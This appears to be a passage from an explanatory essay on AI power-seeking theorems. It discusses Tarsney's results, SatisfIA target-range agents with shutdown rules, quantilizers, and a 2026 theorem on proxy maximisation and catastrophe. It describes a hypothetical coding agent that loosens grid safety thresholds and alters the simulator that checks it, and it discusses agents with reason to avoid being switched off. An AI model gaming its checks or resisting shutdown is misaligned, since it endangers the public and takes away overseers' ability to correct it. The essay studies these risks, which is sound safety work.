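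Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 0.25 instead of 0.11. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of both kinds of agent.

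When an agent's utility has a low cap, many outcomes often satisfy it fully, so it has little use for the power to choose among them. It still has reason to guard against the few outcomes in which it fails, which may include people switching it off before it finishes.

The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a realistic chance of almost complete control. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would help with almost every goal, so Tarsney expects most maximisers to find such power tempting unless they would have to sacrifice a lot to get it or their prospects are already good. The thesis is much less predictive in a world with many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and means giving up other things.

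One agent can also have power without leaving others with less. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza together will each agree to whatever toppings anyone suggests, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and refuse to give way.

None of these results applies directly to a quantilizer, since Tarsney's agent always takes the best option. The theorems help to explain why an opportunity to gain near-complete power would score highly. But a quantilizer whose base distribution is human behaviour would take that opportunity at most 1/q times as often as people would.

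### Do targets remove the reason to seek power?

Heitzig, who leads the SatisfIA project on agents with target ranges, was not persuaded that the counting argument applies to the project's designs. The argument seemed to him to rely on the agent choosing at random from some set of plans, whereas SatisfIA's agents are meant to choose using explicit safety rules.

The 2022 proof requires that an agent's choice depend only on expected utility. The choice need not be random, since the proof also covers maximisers. Heitzig's conclusion still holds for agents whose safety rules consider something other than expected utility, but a target without such rules does not protect against power-seeking.

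Suppose the robot's four outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. If it always picks the outcome worth exactly 2, it stays on in three-quarters of the possible orders, as often as a maximiser would. If it accepts any value from 1 to 2 and picks at random between the two outcomes that qualify, it also stays on three-quarters of the time on average.

If the agent also has a rule to switch off whenever doing so meets the target, it stays on half the time with a target range of 1 to 2, and a quarter of the time with a range of 0 to 2. The wider the target range, the more often the rule can apply.

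In this example the designers wrote the rule with shutdown in mind. A general rule has to measure the agent's power in situations its designers haven't foreseen. Heitzig hopes to use measures of how much the agent could control at each step. Counting every state it could reach is impractical in a complex world, so the project is looking for approximations that a computer can calculate step by step.

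Even a limited task, such as making a few trillion paperclips, could bring a robot into conflict with people. Heitzig thinks the robot should refuse such a task because it would probably interfere with what other people want. He also thinks a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems.

### Why random behaviour can be safer than competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a capable maximiser could be catastrophic even if we don't assume it wants power. Their theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. They compare it with an agent that knows nothing about the environment or what its designers want.

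One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it will probably fail to get any change accepted, and the grid will run as before. If it is extremely capable and has the goal of reducing recorded outages, it may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it may also alter the simulator that checks its work. Recorded outages would then fall, but the risk of a major blackout would rise.

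The theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designers' preferences a proxy must contain if maximising it is to be safe:

information ≥ D / a

Here a is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. D is a KL divergence that compares the value the designers require with the value they would get if the agent maximised an unrelated goal. When a is tiny, most outcomes the designers might approve in advance will turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank a vast number of alternatives correctly.

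Suppose the designers require an average value of 0.5, and an unrelated goal would give a value close to zero, which we enter in the formula as 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is easy to supply. If a is one in 10¹⁸, it needs about 500 million gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues believe that the requirement would be prohibitive in realistic settings, where just describing one outcome might take terabytes, but they don't measure these quantities for any real system.

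The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise from some cases to others. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within known groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. The proof therefore gives reason to worry about extremely capable maximisers under strong assumptions, but it doesn't show that every imperfect proxy leads to catastrophe.

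The same paper supports limiting optimisation. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximises a proxy with a KL penalty for departing from the best uninformed behaviour. They prove that some proxy and penalty strength will outperform the uninformed behaviour, however little information the designers can convey, provided that some of the equally promising uninformed policies are in fact better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof doesn't show how to find the right strength or how large the improvement will be, and it doesn't limit the density ratio of a rare power grab.

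Their uninformed agent is harmless because it acts at random without knowing what its actions will do, like the driver who turns the wheel at random. Turner and Tadepalli's quantilizer starts from a random choice of destination but has the skill to get there. A language model trained on human writing differs from both because it already knows a great deal about how people gain power.
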